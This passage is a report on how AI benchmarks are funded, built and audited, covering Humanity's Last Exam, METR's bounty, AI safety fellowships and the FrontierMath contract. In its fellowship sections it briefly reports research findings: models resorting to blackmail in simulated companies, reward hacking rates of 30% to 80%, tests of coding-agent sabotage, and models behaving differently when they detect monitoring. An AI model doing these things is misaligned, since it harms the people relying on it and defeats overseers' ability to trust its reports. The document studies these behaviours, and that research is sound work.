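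A wrong key makes almost any question look hard. Suppose that a share *q* of submissions has a wrong key. Models answer a share *a* of the sound questions correctly, and they match a wrong key with probability *b*. The filter keeps only questions that the models get "wrong", so the faulty share of what remains is:

*q*(1 − *b*) / [*q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)]

The numerator is the number of faulty questions that pass the filter, and the denominator is the number of all questions that pass it. The table applies the formula to 2,000 submissions, with *q* at 5% and *b* at 2%. All of these inputs are invented. Of the 100 faulty questions, 98 pass the filter.

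| Sound questions that models answer correctly (*a*) | Sound questions that pass | Faulty questions that pass | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 950 | 98 | 9% |
| 70% | 570 | 98 | 15% |
| 90% | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 97% | 57 | 98 | 63% |

The contributors are equally careful in every row, and only the models differ. As the models improve, the filter removes more sound questions while the faulty ones stay. A rule that worked tolerably well with 2024 models would therefore produce a much worse exam with stronger ones.

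When a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by altering the number of answer choices. This removes lucky guesses, but each edit can introduce a mistake, and a contributor who keeps editing until the models fail may stop at a version that contains one.

The filter also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two equally able models each answer half of a large pool of questions correctly, and which questions one gets right is independent of which the other does. If the sponsor keeps only the questions that the first model fails, the first model scores zero on the finished exam and the second scores 50%. The HLE organisers acknowledge that the exam's low initial scores, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, result partly from this selection. They also warn against reading much into small changes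 near zero. Buyers should be careful when comparing a model used in the filter with one that was not.

### The audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, the research lab behind LAB-Bench, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the audit covered the 321 text-only questions in those subjects and used both FutureHouse's own literature-searching agent and independent experts. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

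FutureHouse had an interest in showing that its agent could find such errors, and published literature can itself be wrong or out of date. The organisers also had reasons to defend the exam. They revised their paper in response, and Phan and colleagues now report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public set and about 18% in a biology, chemistry and health subset. The 18% figure comes from a process with several reviewers. If one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, it would be 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the dispute is about how many experts have to object before an answer counts as wrong.

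Even the lowest of these figures is a problem for anyone who relies on the score. If 15.4% of the answer keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%, and it could score higher only by reproducing the mistakes. Contributors could have produced that error rate without being careless. About 19% of attempts got past the models, so if human review then removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, wrong keys in about 3% of attempts would have been enough.

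Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked the whole exam. Outside experts screened every question, several models made eight attempts at each, and in-house experts made the final decision. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections for questions that seemed repairable. The group approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

More than 668 questions were usable, because many repairs changed only the written solution, which plays no part in scoring. Model scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. On the text-only questions with such changes, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. On all the text-only questions, it rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, a gain of 10 points. If the changed questions account for the whole gain, they make up about 26% of the exam. Most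 of the other models' scores give nearly the same share. Some of those changes fixed garbled notation, so 26% is not an estimate of how many answers were wrong.

After the repairs, all seven models in the main comparison scored higher on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. The formula would predict this, because a question with a wrong key can pass the filter without being hard. Another possible explanation is that the new keys favor the answers models tend to give, since models helped find and repair the faulty questions. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, but the one among the seven gained less than GPT-5.2.

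The repairs broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the seven models unchanged, so a buyer who only wanted to know which model was best would have got the same answer from the faulty exam. But a regulator who required extra safeguards from any model scoring above 40% would have reached a different decision about GPT-5.2, which scores below 40% on the original exam and above it on the repaired version. The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting. As with Cybench, readers need to know which version produced a score.

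### Paying for the length of a task

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, opened a bounty for agent tasks in December 2023. It did not require tasks to defeat current models, and measured difficulty by how long a task would take a human professional. METR's *Bounty* asked for tasks of more than two hours, ideally with some of more than twenty, and paid for work at three stages:

- An idea earned a one-in-ten chance of $200 if METR developed it into a full specification.
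- A detailed specification that METR liked earned $200.
- A working task earned three times what it would cost to pay a person to complete it, plus a possible bonus for qualities such as originality or relevance to a serious threat.

METR's base price was $3,000 for a task that would take ten hours for a software engineer earning $100 an hour, and a 50% bonus would bring it to $4,500. METR told contributors the price when it approved their specification, before they did most of the work. HLE contributors did not know what they would earn until after the judging.

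METR also required contributors to have their tasks tested by someone other than the author who had no special knowledge of the solution. The tester had to work through the task and record their progress and any problems. The contributor could share the bounty with the tester, and METR expected testing to be a substantial part of the labour. If a task had a wrong answer or a missing file, every model might fail it, but the tester probably would too, and the author would have to fix the task.

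The later version of the programme paid at least $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete the task. A contributor could therefore earn more by padding a task with tedious steps, so METR estimated the hours itself, using the contributor's test or one of its own. This is only a partial safeguard, because unclear instructions also slow a tester down. The progress log helps because it shows whether the tester spent the time solving the problem or working out what the author meant.

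METR paid out more than $100,000, which would buy about 33 ten-hour tasks at $300 an hour. By 18 November 2024, it had stopped taking new submissions. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* invited people to build tasks under contract instead. A contractor can count on being paid, and the sponsor can ask for the tasks it lacks.

In the same month, the AI Security Institute (AISI) opened a bounty for tests of autonomous AI systems and for agent scaffolding. It asked applicants to submit an idea first, and extended the deadline because interest was higher than expected. Asking for ideas first spares unsuccessful applicants from building something nobody buys. It also makes the bounty more like a grant call, because the sponsor has to judge proposals instead of finished work. AISI also bought evaluations through ordinary contracts. A notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site,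 describes one that ended in March 2025 and aimed to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite".

Paying per item tends to favour short questions with answers that are easy to check, because the sponsor has to decide fairly and at low cost whether to pay for each one. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, and the humanities and social sciences together 9%. The organisers say that a high score would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own. METR's hourly price removes the advantage of short tasks, but tasks that are easy to check still have an advantage. METR preferred automatic scoring and tasks that an agent could do by writing code or typing commands. Neither design would attract many tests of, for example, whether a model gives a grieving person good advice over several weeks.

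### Prizes for finished work

A sponsor can also offer prizes for whole benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition offered $250,000 in prizes for AI safety benchmarks. One winner was Cybench, the hacking benchmark that Open Philanthropy had already supported. Judges can examine a finished benchmark's tasks and results, which a grantmaker cannot do with a proposal. But only teams with other money can afford to build a benchmark on the chance of winning, so a prize may mostly reward good work that would have been done anyway. To attract new entrants, a sponsor could pay shortlisted teams a small sum before the final round.

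The ARC Prize pays people to solve test questions rather than write them. Its organisers write visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, and contestants enter programs that try to solve unseen puzzles. In 2024, entrants had to publish their code to collect prize money, so other researchers could learn how the best programs worked. This kind of prize pays people to saturate the benchmark, so its organisers need a separate budget for writing harder puzzles.

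AI developers also offer bounties for finding weaknesses in their own models' safeguards. How much outsiders can learn from a bounty depends largely on who may enter and what they may publish. OpenAI's 2025 bounty on biological safeguards, for example, admitted people by application or invitation and placed all findings under a non-disclosure agreement. There are good reasons to keep dangerous details secret, but if the agreement covers everything, only the developer can tell the public how many people tried and how many succeeded. A better agreement would let entrants publish those totals once the developer has had time to fix the problem.

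### What expert question writers cost

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that good test questions become more expensive as models improve. They express the usefulness of a question for comparing models as:

*d* = φ(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z*, from 0 to 1, is how much developers or their models have already been exposed to the question. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals ability. A question that every model fails is therefore as useless for comparing them as one that every model passes, at least until the models improve. This is another argument against accepting only questions that every current model fails.

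As *c* rises, sponsors need harder questions, and fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang support this with data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. On average, these professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% for the hardest tasks and rarest credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

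The data cover many kinds of AI work, not just writing benchmark questions, and micro1 benefits if clients believe experts are scarce. The model also assumes that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with difficulty. The pay data support this only modestly, because a premium 28 points higher makes an hour of work roughly a quarter more expensive. The hours and failed drafts behind each question probably matter more. HLE logged 28 attempts for every question in its final public set.

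Suppose a specialist normally earns $150 an hour and charges 40% more for this work, or $210. Writing a question takes six hours, including failed drafts, and a second specialist at the same rate needs three hours to solve it independently. Each question costs $1,890, and an exam of 2,500 such questions costs $4.7 million, more than nine times HLE's prize pool. These figures are invented, but they suggest that HLE's contributors and reviewers did much of the work in return for authorship or nothing. A sponsor that can't offer authorship on a famous exam may have to pay in cash, as Epoch AI did with the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath.

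### Designing a bounty

A sponsor first has to decide what counts as hard. If models must fail every question, the pool will fill with questions whose answer keys are wrong. It is safer to require that a second expert can solve each question, and to accept some that one or two models get right. The questions that some models get right also help distinguish between models from the first day. If the sponsor uses models as a filter, it should name them and report their scores separately from other models' scores.

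Reviewers need to be paid for finding faults as well as for approving questions. In the invented case where models answer 90% of sound questions, 288 questions get through the filter and 98 of them are faulty. Paying a specialist to spend three hours on each at $210 an hour costs about $181,000. If this catches 80% of the faulty questions, the faulty share falls from 34% to about 9%. The specialists should solve each question before seeing the official answer, because seeing it first might persuade them. The sponsor can also add a few questions with known mistakes to measure how many the reviewers catch.

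A sponsor that cannot afford to review every question can start with those on which several models confidently give the same answer and that answer differs from the key. On the HLE questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 points to 28 after the corrections, so much of its apparent overconfidence came from errors in the exam. But confident disagreement is only a reason to check a question. If reviewers adopt the models' answer without checking, they will lose the questions on which all the models make the same mistake, which are some of the most valuable.

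A sponsor should set its prices according to which questions it lacks. It can use a flat fee to attract short questions or an hourly rate to attract long ones. If it has plenty of mathematics questions and none on nursing, it can pay more for nursing questions and publish the higher price in advance so that nurses have a reason to take part. Paying per question doesn't work for subjects where nobody can check the answers quickly, so a sponsor should commission those tests from a team or fund them with a grant.

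Submissions may also arrive faster than anyone can read them. Briefly's *Curl shutters bug bounty program to stop AI slop* recounts how the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended its bounty for software flaws in January 2026 after AI-generated reports swamped its maintainers. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, also stopped taking submissions. Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* quotes its explanation that AI-assisted discovery of flaws had outpaced the capacity to fix them. Benchmark bounties face the same risk, since a model can produce a thousand plausible exam questions in an afternoon. A sponsor can limit how many items each person submits, ask for a short outline first, or take a small deposit and return it for any serious attempt. Deposits deter honest contributors with little money, so limiting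 submissions is usually the better first step.

Secrecy has to begin before the first submission. METR told contributors to keep tasks off the public web and to turn off chat history when they used an AI assistant. A sponsor that tests submissions on commercial models sends the questions to the developers' servers, so it should get a written promise that the developers will not train on them. Contributors will know their own questions, so questions for a held-out set should come from people who have agreed not to share or reuse them.

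Finally, the sponsor should keep some of the money to check the questions after release. The HLE organisers offered a bounty for error reports, but FutureHouse still found many errors afterwards. People who hunt for errors choose which questions to check, and they may never check an obscure one in organic chemistry. Paying specialists to solve a random sample of 200 questions would let the sponsor estimate the error rate for the whole exam. If the rate is too high, the sponsor can pay for a full check, publish a numbered new version, and run the main models on both versions so that readers can still compare old scores with new ones.

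## How fellowships steer people toward evaluation projects

A fellowship usually lasts several months and comes with a stipend, a computing budget and a mentor who meets the fellow about once a week. In return, the programme expects something public at the end, most often a paper.

MATS is an educational nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Its *Summer 2026* describes its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Astra is a similar programme at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships. The table gives the latest terms from MATS, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026). The figure for OpenAI's pay comes from Particle's *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* (2026).

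| Programme | Length | Stipend | Computing budget | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks from January 2027 | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $16,000 a month | Donors, including Coefficient Giving |
| Astra | September 2026 to February 2027 | $8,400 a month | Up to $15,000 a month | Constellation |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $4,615 a week, or about $20,000 a month | About $15,000 a month | Anthropic |
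| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 2026 to February 2027 | $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month | About $15,000 a month | OpenAI |

The developers pay fellows roughly two to three times as much in cash as the independent programmes do. Anthropic's figure comes from its posting for economics and policy fellows; a year earlier, it offered its safety fellows $3,850 a week. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic programme since early 2025.

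At these rates, a technical MATS fellow costs up to about $62,000 in stipend and computing, and an Anthropic fellow about $140,000. Both are below the $200,000 minimum in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for benchmarks, though neither figure includes the mentor's time.

### How a topic gets chosen

Funders choose which programmes to support, programmes choose mentors, and mentors propose most of the projects. MATS names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as donors. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to mentor that cohort, which had 57 mentors. Fellowship applicants then pick from "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda.

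Some streams give fellows much more freedom to choose their projects than others. MATS's *Autumn 2026* includes a stream in which fellows build defensive cybersecurity benchmarks. The mentors assign the direction, and fellows decide how to carry it out. A biosecurity mentor in the same cohort gives fellows wide latitude to suggest their own projects, subject to the mentor's agreement.

Developers' staff have the most influence in a large shared stream on the safety of language models. At the start of the summer 2026 programme, Anthropic ran a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organisations pitched projects. Fellows could also pitch ideas. They had about a week to try projects before stating their preferences. The researcher who had pitched a project became its primary mentor and had the main say over its milestones. By autumn,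 MATS was calling the stream the "Anthropic Stream". Knowing who paid these fellows would not reveal Anthropic's part in choosing their topics.

When a developer runs its own fellowship, it selects and pays the fellows and supplies the mentors who pitch the projects. Anthropic expects the work to fit its research priorities. Its fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's fellows get no access to internal systems. Fellows in both programmes therefore can't easily build tests that need unreleased models or training records, but outsiders can repeat much of their work.

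These limits also mean fellows cannot replace a developer's internal safety staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its programme hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. The timing doesn't establish why OpenAI launched the programme.

Independent and developer programmes also overlap. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 11 mentors for technical research. Three of them work for OpenAI or Anthropic and take part through their employers' fellowships, which Constellation helps run. Of the 34 mentors for strategy and governance, 13 work for Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose staff can therefore shape projects directly as well as through grants.

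Fellows also have to think about their next job. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and found that employers learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who had, than from credentials or even publications. This suggests that a fellow who hopes to join a developer will favour projects its staff care about and avoid ones that might embarrass it. No programme has published evidence that fellows do this, and some of their work suggests otherwise. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 advanced models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

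### How many fellows work on evaluation

MATS (2025) published a full list of 71 research posters from its summer 2025 cohort of 98 fellows. The programme labelled 14 of them (20%) as evaluation projects, though the share depends on how projects are counted.

That label is loose. It covers a project that trained models to write more secure code, but leaves out a benchmark of attacks on blockchain programs, which MATS filed under security. A narrower rule counts a poster only if its description presents a benchmark, a tool for running evaluations or a new test environment as a main product. Six posters, or 8%, meet that rule:

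- Bloom, which generates tests of a model's behaviour automatically.
- Petri, which uses an AI agent to probe another model.
- ImpossibleBench, which measures reward hacking, or gaining credit for a task without properly doing it.
- The benchmark of attacks on blockchain programs.
- AlignArena, a platform for running agent evaluations without writing code.
- A realistic setting for testing whether a coding agent would sabotage software.

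The descriptions are only a sentence or two long, and another reader might add two or three borderline cases.

The following cohort had 87 fellows, and MATS (2026) labelled 6 of its 54 posters, or 11%, as evaluations. MATS again put some tests in other categories. For example, CIABench, which measures whether models can tell that someone is monitoring them, appears under oversight and control. Two cohorts are too few to show a decline, especially since MATS may have sorted their posters differently.

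Under either rule, most fellows worked on something other than evaluation. The largest group in summer 2025 studied oversight and control, and the largest in winter 2026 studied interpretability, the inner workings of models. If fellowships steer people toward evaluation, they seem to do so more through individual mentors than through the programme as a whole. For example, Stephen McAleer mentored both the Bloom and Petri projects.

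### Who was behind three of the tests

Petri lets a researcher test a hunch about a model's behaviour in 10 to 20 minutes instead of spending weeks building a test. MATS lists it under Kai Fronsdal, with McAleer as mentor, and Anthropic includes it among its own fellows' published work. Both programmes probably paid for part of it, but neither gives a breakdown. Anthropic has used Petri to test its Claude models, and AISI has built tests with it.

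The blockchain benchmark has a similar history. Winnie Xiao presented it at MATS in August 2025, with Alan Chan as mentor. It measured in dollars how much a model could steal by exploiting smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. By January 2026, Anthropic listed a project by Xiao and Cole Killian, mentored by Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng, in which agents found $4.6 million worth of such exploits. This project very likely continued the same work. Anthropic cites it as proof that AI agents can already carry out profitable attacks on their own, so its clearest use so far is as a finding rather than a test that others run on each new model.

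Srikar Appalaraju developed ImpossibleBench with Joe Benton of Anthropic as mentor. ImpossibleBench found reward hacking rates of 30% to 80% in leading models. MATS lists it under its own cohort, so the programme's donors presumably paid for the work, while an AI developer's employee guided it. The MATS list doesn't record who later used the benchmark.

Two programmes can claim the same project, so a funder who adds up their published outputs will count some work twice. A reader needs both the programme's name and the mentor's employer to trace a benchmark's origins. Programmes could easily include both in their project lists.

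### New tests and old ones

Short placements plausibly favour new datasets over slower work such as validation, replication and upkeep, and the programmes' own terms give some support to this. MATS says it scopes technical projects to produce a paper, evaluation suite, software tool or report by the end of the programme. OpenAI asks for a substantial output such as a "paper, benchmark, or dataset". *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, an undated list for newcomers, is meant to collect ideas that would take days or weeks and projects that could easily become academic papers.

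The summer 2025 list supports the claim only in part. None of the 71 descriptions mentions maintaining an existing benchmark, correcting its answers or repeating an earlier experiment unchanged. But several fellows examined whether existing tests could be trusted. One asked whether Anthropic's findings about harmful behaviour in simulated companies would hold in coding tasks and more natural settings. Others studied whether models detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. In the next cohort, one team built safeguards against bias from experimenters' expectations into evaluation software, and another found that standard public benchmarks could not distinguish a general gain in ability from overfitting to the benchmark.

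The fellows' projects on these lists include some validation but no upkeep. Nobody has compared the lists with the output of longer programmes, so it is unclear whether short placements are the cause. Another possible cause is that upkeep yields few papers, however long a placement lasts.

Time doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to validation. A MATS fellow works 40 hours a week for twelve weeks, or 480 hours. At three hours a question, a fellow with the right expertise could independently solve 160 questions from an exam such as Humanity's Last Exam, enough for a useful estimate of its error rate. MATS says about 75% of fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months. A funder who wants more validation could ask mentors to propose validation projects and count a published audit as equal to a new benchmark.

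Fellowships are less suited to funding the upkeep of evaluations because, like project grants, they run out. A few of the employers MATS interviewed suggested shortening placements to four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. Others said three months was already too short to tell whether someone could work independently.

### What fellowships add

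Fellowships bring in people who might not get in by other routes. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or earlier work in machine learning, and has taken fellows from physics and cybersecurity. A newcomer can get $15,000 a month for computing and weekly advice from a specialist. Few universities are likely to offer a first-year student the same, although none of the programmes has published a comparison.

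Fellowships can also lead to new evaluators. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. An Astra fellow joined METR's policy team straight after the programme. Astra fellows have published an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model. A fellowship can fund such work even if neither the developer nor a customer has commissioned it.

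A shortage of supervisors limits how far fellowships can grow. The organisations MATS interviewed had plenty of promising junior candidates but too few senior people to supervise them. Developers employ many of the available mentors, so a programme that excluded developers' staff would probably have to shrink or accept less experienced mentors. As a compromise, a programme could give each fellow a second mentor who doesn't work for a developer, and let that mentor approve changes to the project's scope.

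### Where fellows go, and what nobody has measured

MATS has 631 alumni and says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Constellation reports over 80% for Astra's first cohort, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and AISI among the employers. Neither figure shows how many joined developers. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its own past fellows went on to work there full-time on safety.

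In January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer, a figure that may include people who didn't join. It also reported that over 80% had produced papers, while Anthropic's current page lists over 65% as having published work. The newer figure covers more people, and recent fellows may not have had time to publish, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the programme got worse.

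A job at a developer may not involve evaluation or even safety. In a 2024 MATS survey, three alumni who had completed the programme before winter 2023–24 said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a model.

None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done otherwise. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 programmes, including MATS, Astra and Anthropic's, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. In an earlier MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But only 46% of alumni answered the survey, and 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without the programme.

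Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied that its main goal is to speed up strong researchers' careers, not to place people who would otherwise have missed out. He added that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal studies of MATS, which remain unpublished.

The audit proposes comparing where applicants who were narrowly accepted and those who were narrowly rejected work eighteen months later. No programme has published a measurement of whether fellowships change research topics, but the same design could test this. A programme would record each applicant's preferred topic before selection, then compare the topics of both groups' later papers.

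One cohort might be too small to show whether a fellowship steers people toward evaluation. Suppose that 30% of 60 new fellows later work on evaluation, compared with 15% of 60 applicants who narrowly missed a place. The estimated effect is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 30. Programmes would need to pool several cohorts to get a useful estimate. They should also report results separately for streams led by developers' staff, because an average across all streams could hide an effect that occurs only there.

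## Benchmarks commissioned by AI developers

A developer that wants a test of a particular ability can commission a benchmark from an outside organisation instead of waiting for a fellow or grant applicant to propose one. The organisation gets paid for work that donors may not want to fund, and the developer gets a test that its own staff did not write, which makes a high score look more convincing. How trustworthy the score is depends partly on the contract, which determines who owns the questions, who has the answers and when the public learns who paid. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that the nonprofit Epoch AI built for OpenAI.

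### How Epoch built and announced FrontierMath

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Epoch then approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical expertise, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch doesn't name the other potential funders. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for proposals covered only agents, so a mathematics exam would have been a poor fit.

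In September 2024, Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD, for the project, according to Scientific American. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer could check and that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* reports that contributors were paid roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. At those rates, 300 problems would cost between $90,000 and $300,000, not counting reviewers, salaries and software.

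Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the FrontierMath benchmark on 8 November 2024. None of the six leading models they had tested solved more than 2% of the problems. The accompanying paper named no sponsor.

On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and reported a score of 25.2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch added a sentence to its paper the same day that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not reveal in that sentence that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the answers. It explained both in January 2025, after contributors and other researchers complained.

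### What the contract allowed

The table gives the terms as Epoch described them that month. The promise about training comes from Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, as quoted in The Decoder.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owns all 300 commissioned problems |
| Access | OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set |
| Held-out set | 50 problems, which Epoch was still finalising in January 2025 |
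| Testing | Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results |
| Sharing | Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and answers to anyone else |
| Secrecy | Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor |
| Training | OpenAI promised verbally not to train models on the problems |

Some of these terms protected Epoch's independence, such as its right to publish a bad score for an OpenAI model. But the secrecy clause let OpenAI decide when the public would learn of OpenAI's role. Before the November announcement, Epoch asked for permission to disclose that role. It received permission shortly before the o3 launch, so for six weeks readers had no reason to suspect that a developer was involved.

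The clause does not fully explain why the mathematicians did not know about the funding. Epoch acknowledges that the contract allowed it to tell them an AI company was paying. It told some of them, but not systematically.

The promise about training was verbal, which makes it harder to enforce, and it didn't cover other uses of the problems. Without training on a benchmark's questions, a developer can still test twenty trial versions of a model on it and keep the one that scores best. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. The short time between the writing of the problems and the o3 launch makes that plausible, but outsiders could not check it.

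Epoch also could not check the score in December. Besiroglu initially described the held-out set as if it already existed, but Glazer wrote that Epoch was still developing it and could not vouch for OpenAI's result until it had tested o3 on the set. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately.

### Contributors' objections and Epoch's reply

The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most of them reportedly believed that only Epoch would use their work. Some critics argued that if the mathematicians had known who the client was, part of the group would have refused to help an AI developer build better models, or would have charged a company more than they charged a nonprofit.

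There was also a dispute about competition. OpenAI could use hundreds of expert problems to measure its progress whenever it liked, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch to test their models. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI should disclose the business arrangement, whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly, and whether it had used the material to generate more training data. One contributor thought even a written promise would offer little reassurance, since nobody outside the company could verify it.

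If researchers train a model on the problems in the developer's own test, they lose a reliable way to tell whether the next model is better at mathematics. This gives the researchers a reason to keep the test clean, but it does less to restrain a company that wants an impressive score for a product launch.

Epoch accepted most of the criticism of its own conduct. Besiroglu, who has since left to co-lead a start-up that makes benchmarks and training data, said that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open from the start, particularly with the mathematicians. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Its later reports on FrontierMath scores state which problems OpenAI has. Epoch did not renegotiate OpenAI's ownership, and OpenAI later commissioned a harder set, known as Tier 4,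 to follow the original problems, which make up Tiers 1 to 3.

### Why o3 later scored about 10%

After OpenAI released o3 to the public in 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of around 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The earlier 25% score came from a version that used more computing power than the released model.

OpenAI had partly disclosed this. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone at Epoch pointed out that the o3 announcement included two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The commenter did not know exactly what produced the higher score, but was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model.

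The choice of model version and computing power apparently changed o3's score by a factor of two and a half. Critics had focused on whether OpenAI had seen the answers, but nobody has shown that this access raised the score at all. A customer who bought o3 because of the 25% score would have been disappointed even if OpenAI had never seen the problems. A contract for a benchmark should therefore cover how the client describes its test conditions as well as who may see the questions.

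### Epoch's clients and donors today

Epoch AI still works for OpenAI. Epoch's *Funders* lists two OpenAI projects for 2026, an audit of the FrontierMath data and a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a newer benchmark of unsolved questions. Google DeepMind is listed as a client for model evaluations in 2025 and for a 2026 test of its AI co-mathematician, a research tool that scored 48% on Tier 4 according to *AI Co-Mathematician*. The list also includes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch disclosed that Google had commissioned the evaluation of its model and said that Epoch had kept editorial control.

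Most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026, and its listed grants to Epoch since June 2022 total $47.8 million. One of them, for $70,000 in March 2025, paid for improvements to FrontierMath. This support makes it easier for Epoch to turn down a client whose terms it dislikes, but it also leaves Epoch's agenda heavily dependent on one foundation.

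Epoch doesn't publish what each client pays, so readers can't work out how much income it would lose if OpenAI left. It says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do and uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research. It has also chosen to disclose that it invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio. Both facts are relevant to its independence. Publishing even a rough range for each client, such as "$100,000 to $500,000", would make its disclosures much more informative.

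### What the audit found

In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose after human reviewers went through them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final counts from the new version released on 12 June.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 | 350 |
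| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

In November 2024, Epoch had estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. The audit found eight times as many. Epoch's expert reviewers were probably as short of time as those of Humanity's Last Exam, since a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Models that could solve many of the problems had probably become better at finding mistakes than a person with only an afternoon to look for them.

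If every faulty problem had an official answer that no correct solution would match, a perfect model would have scored about 57% on the old Tiers 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, scored 50% on that version. A reader might have concluded that the model could not solve half of the problems, when its score may have been close to the highest possible with correct answers. That maximum may have been higher than 57%, because some errors may have left the answer unchanged or may not have stopped a model from working out what the author meant.

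Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose after the corrections and that the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. No model scored above 2% when the benchmark launched, and nineteen months later it was nearly saturated.

OpenAI paid for an audit of a test that it owned and that was used to compare its models with those of its rivals. This was a conflict of interest, but the published results show no sign of favouritism, since a competitor came first on the corrected version. Without OpenAI's funding, the audit might not have happened, because few donors want to pay to have tests checked for errors.

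### How much a held-out set can show

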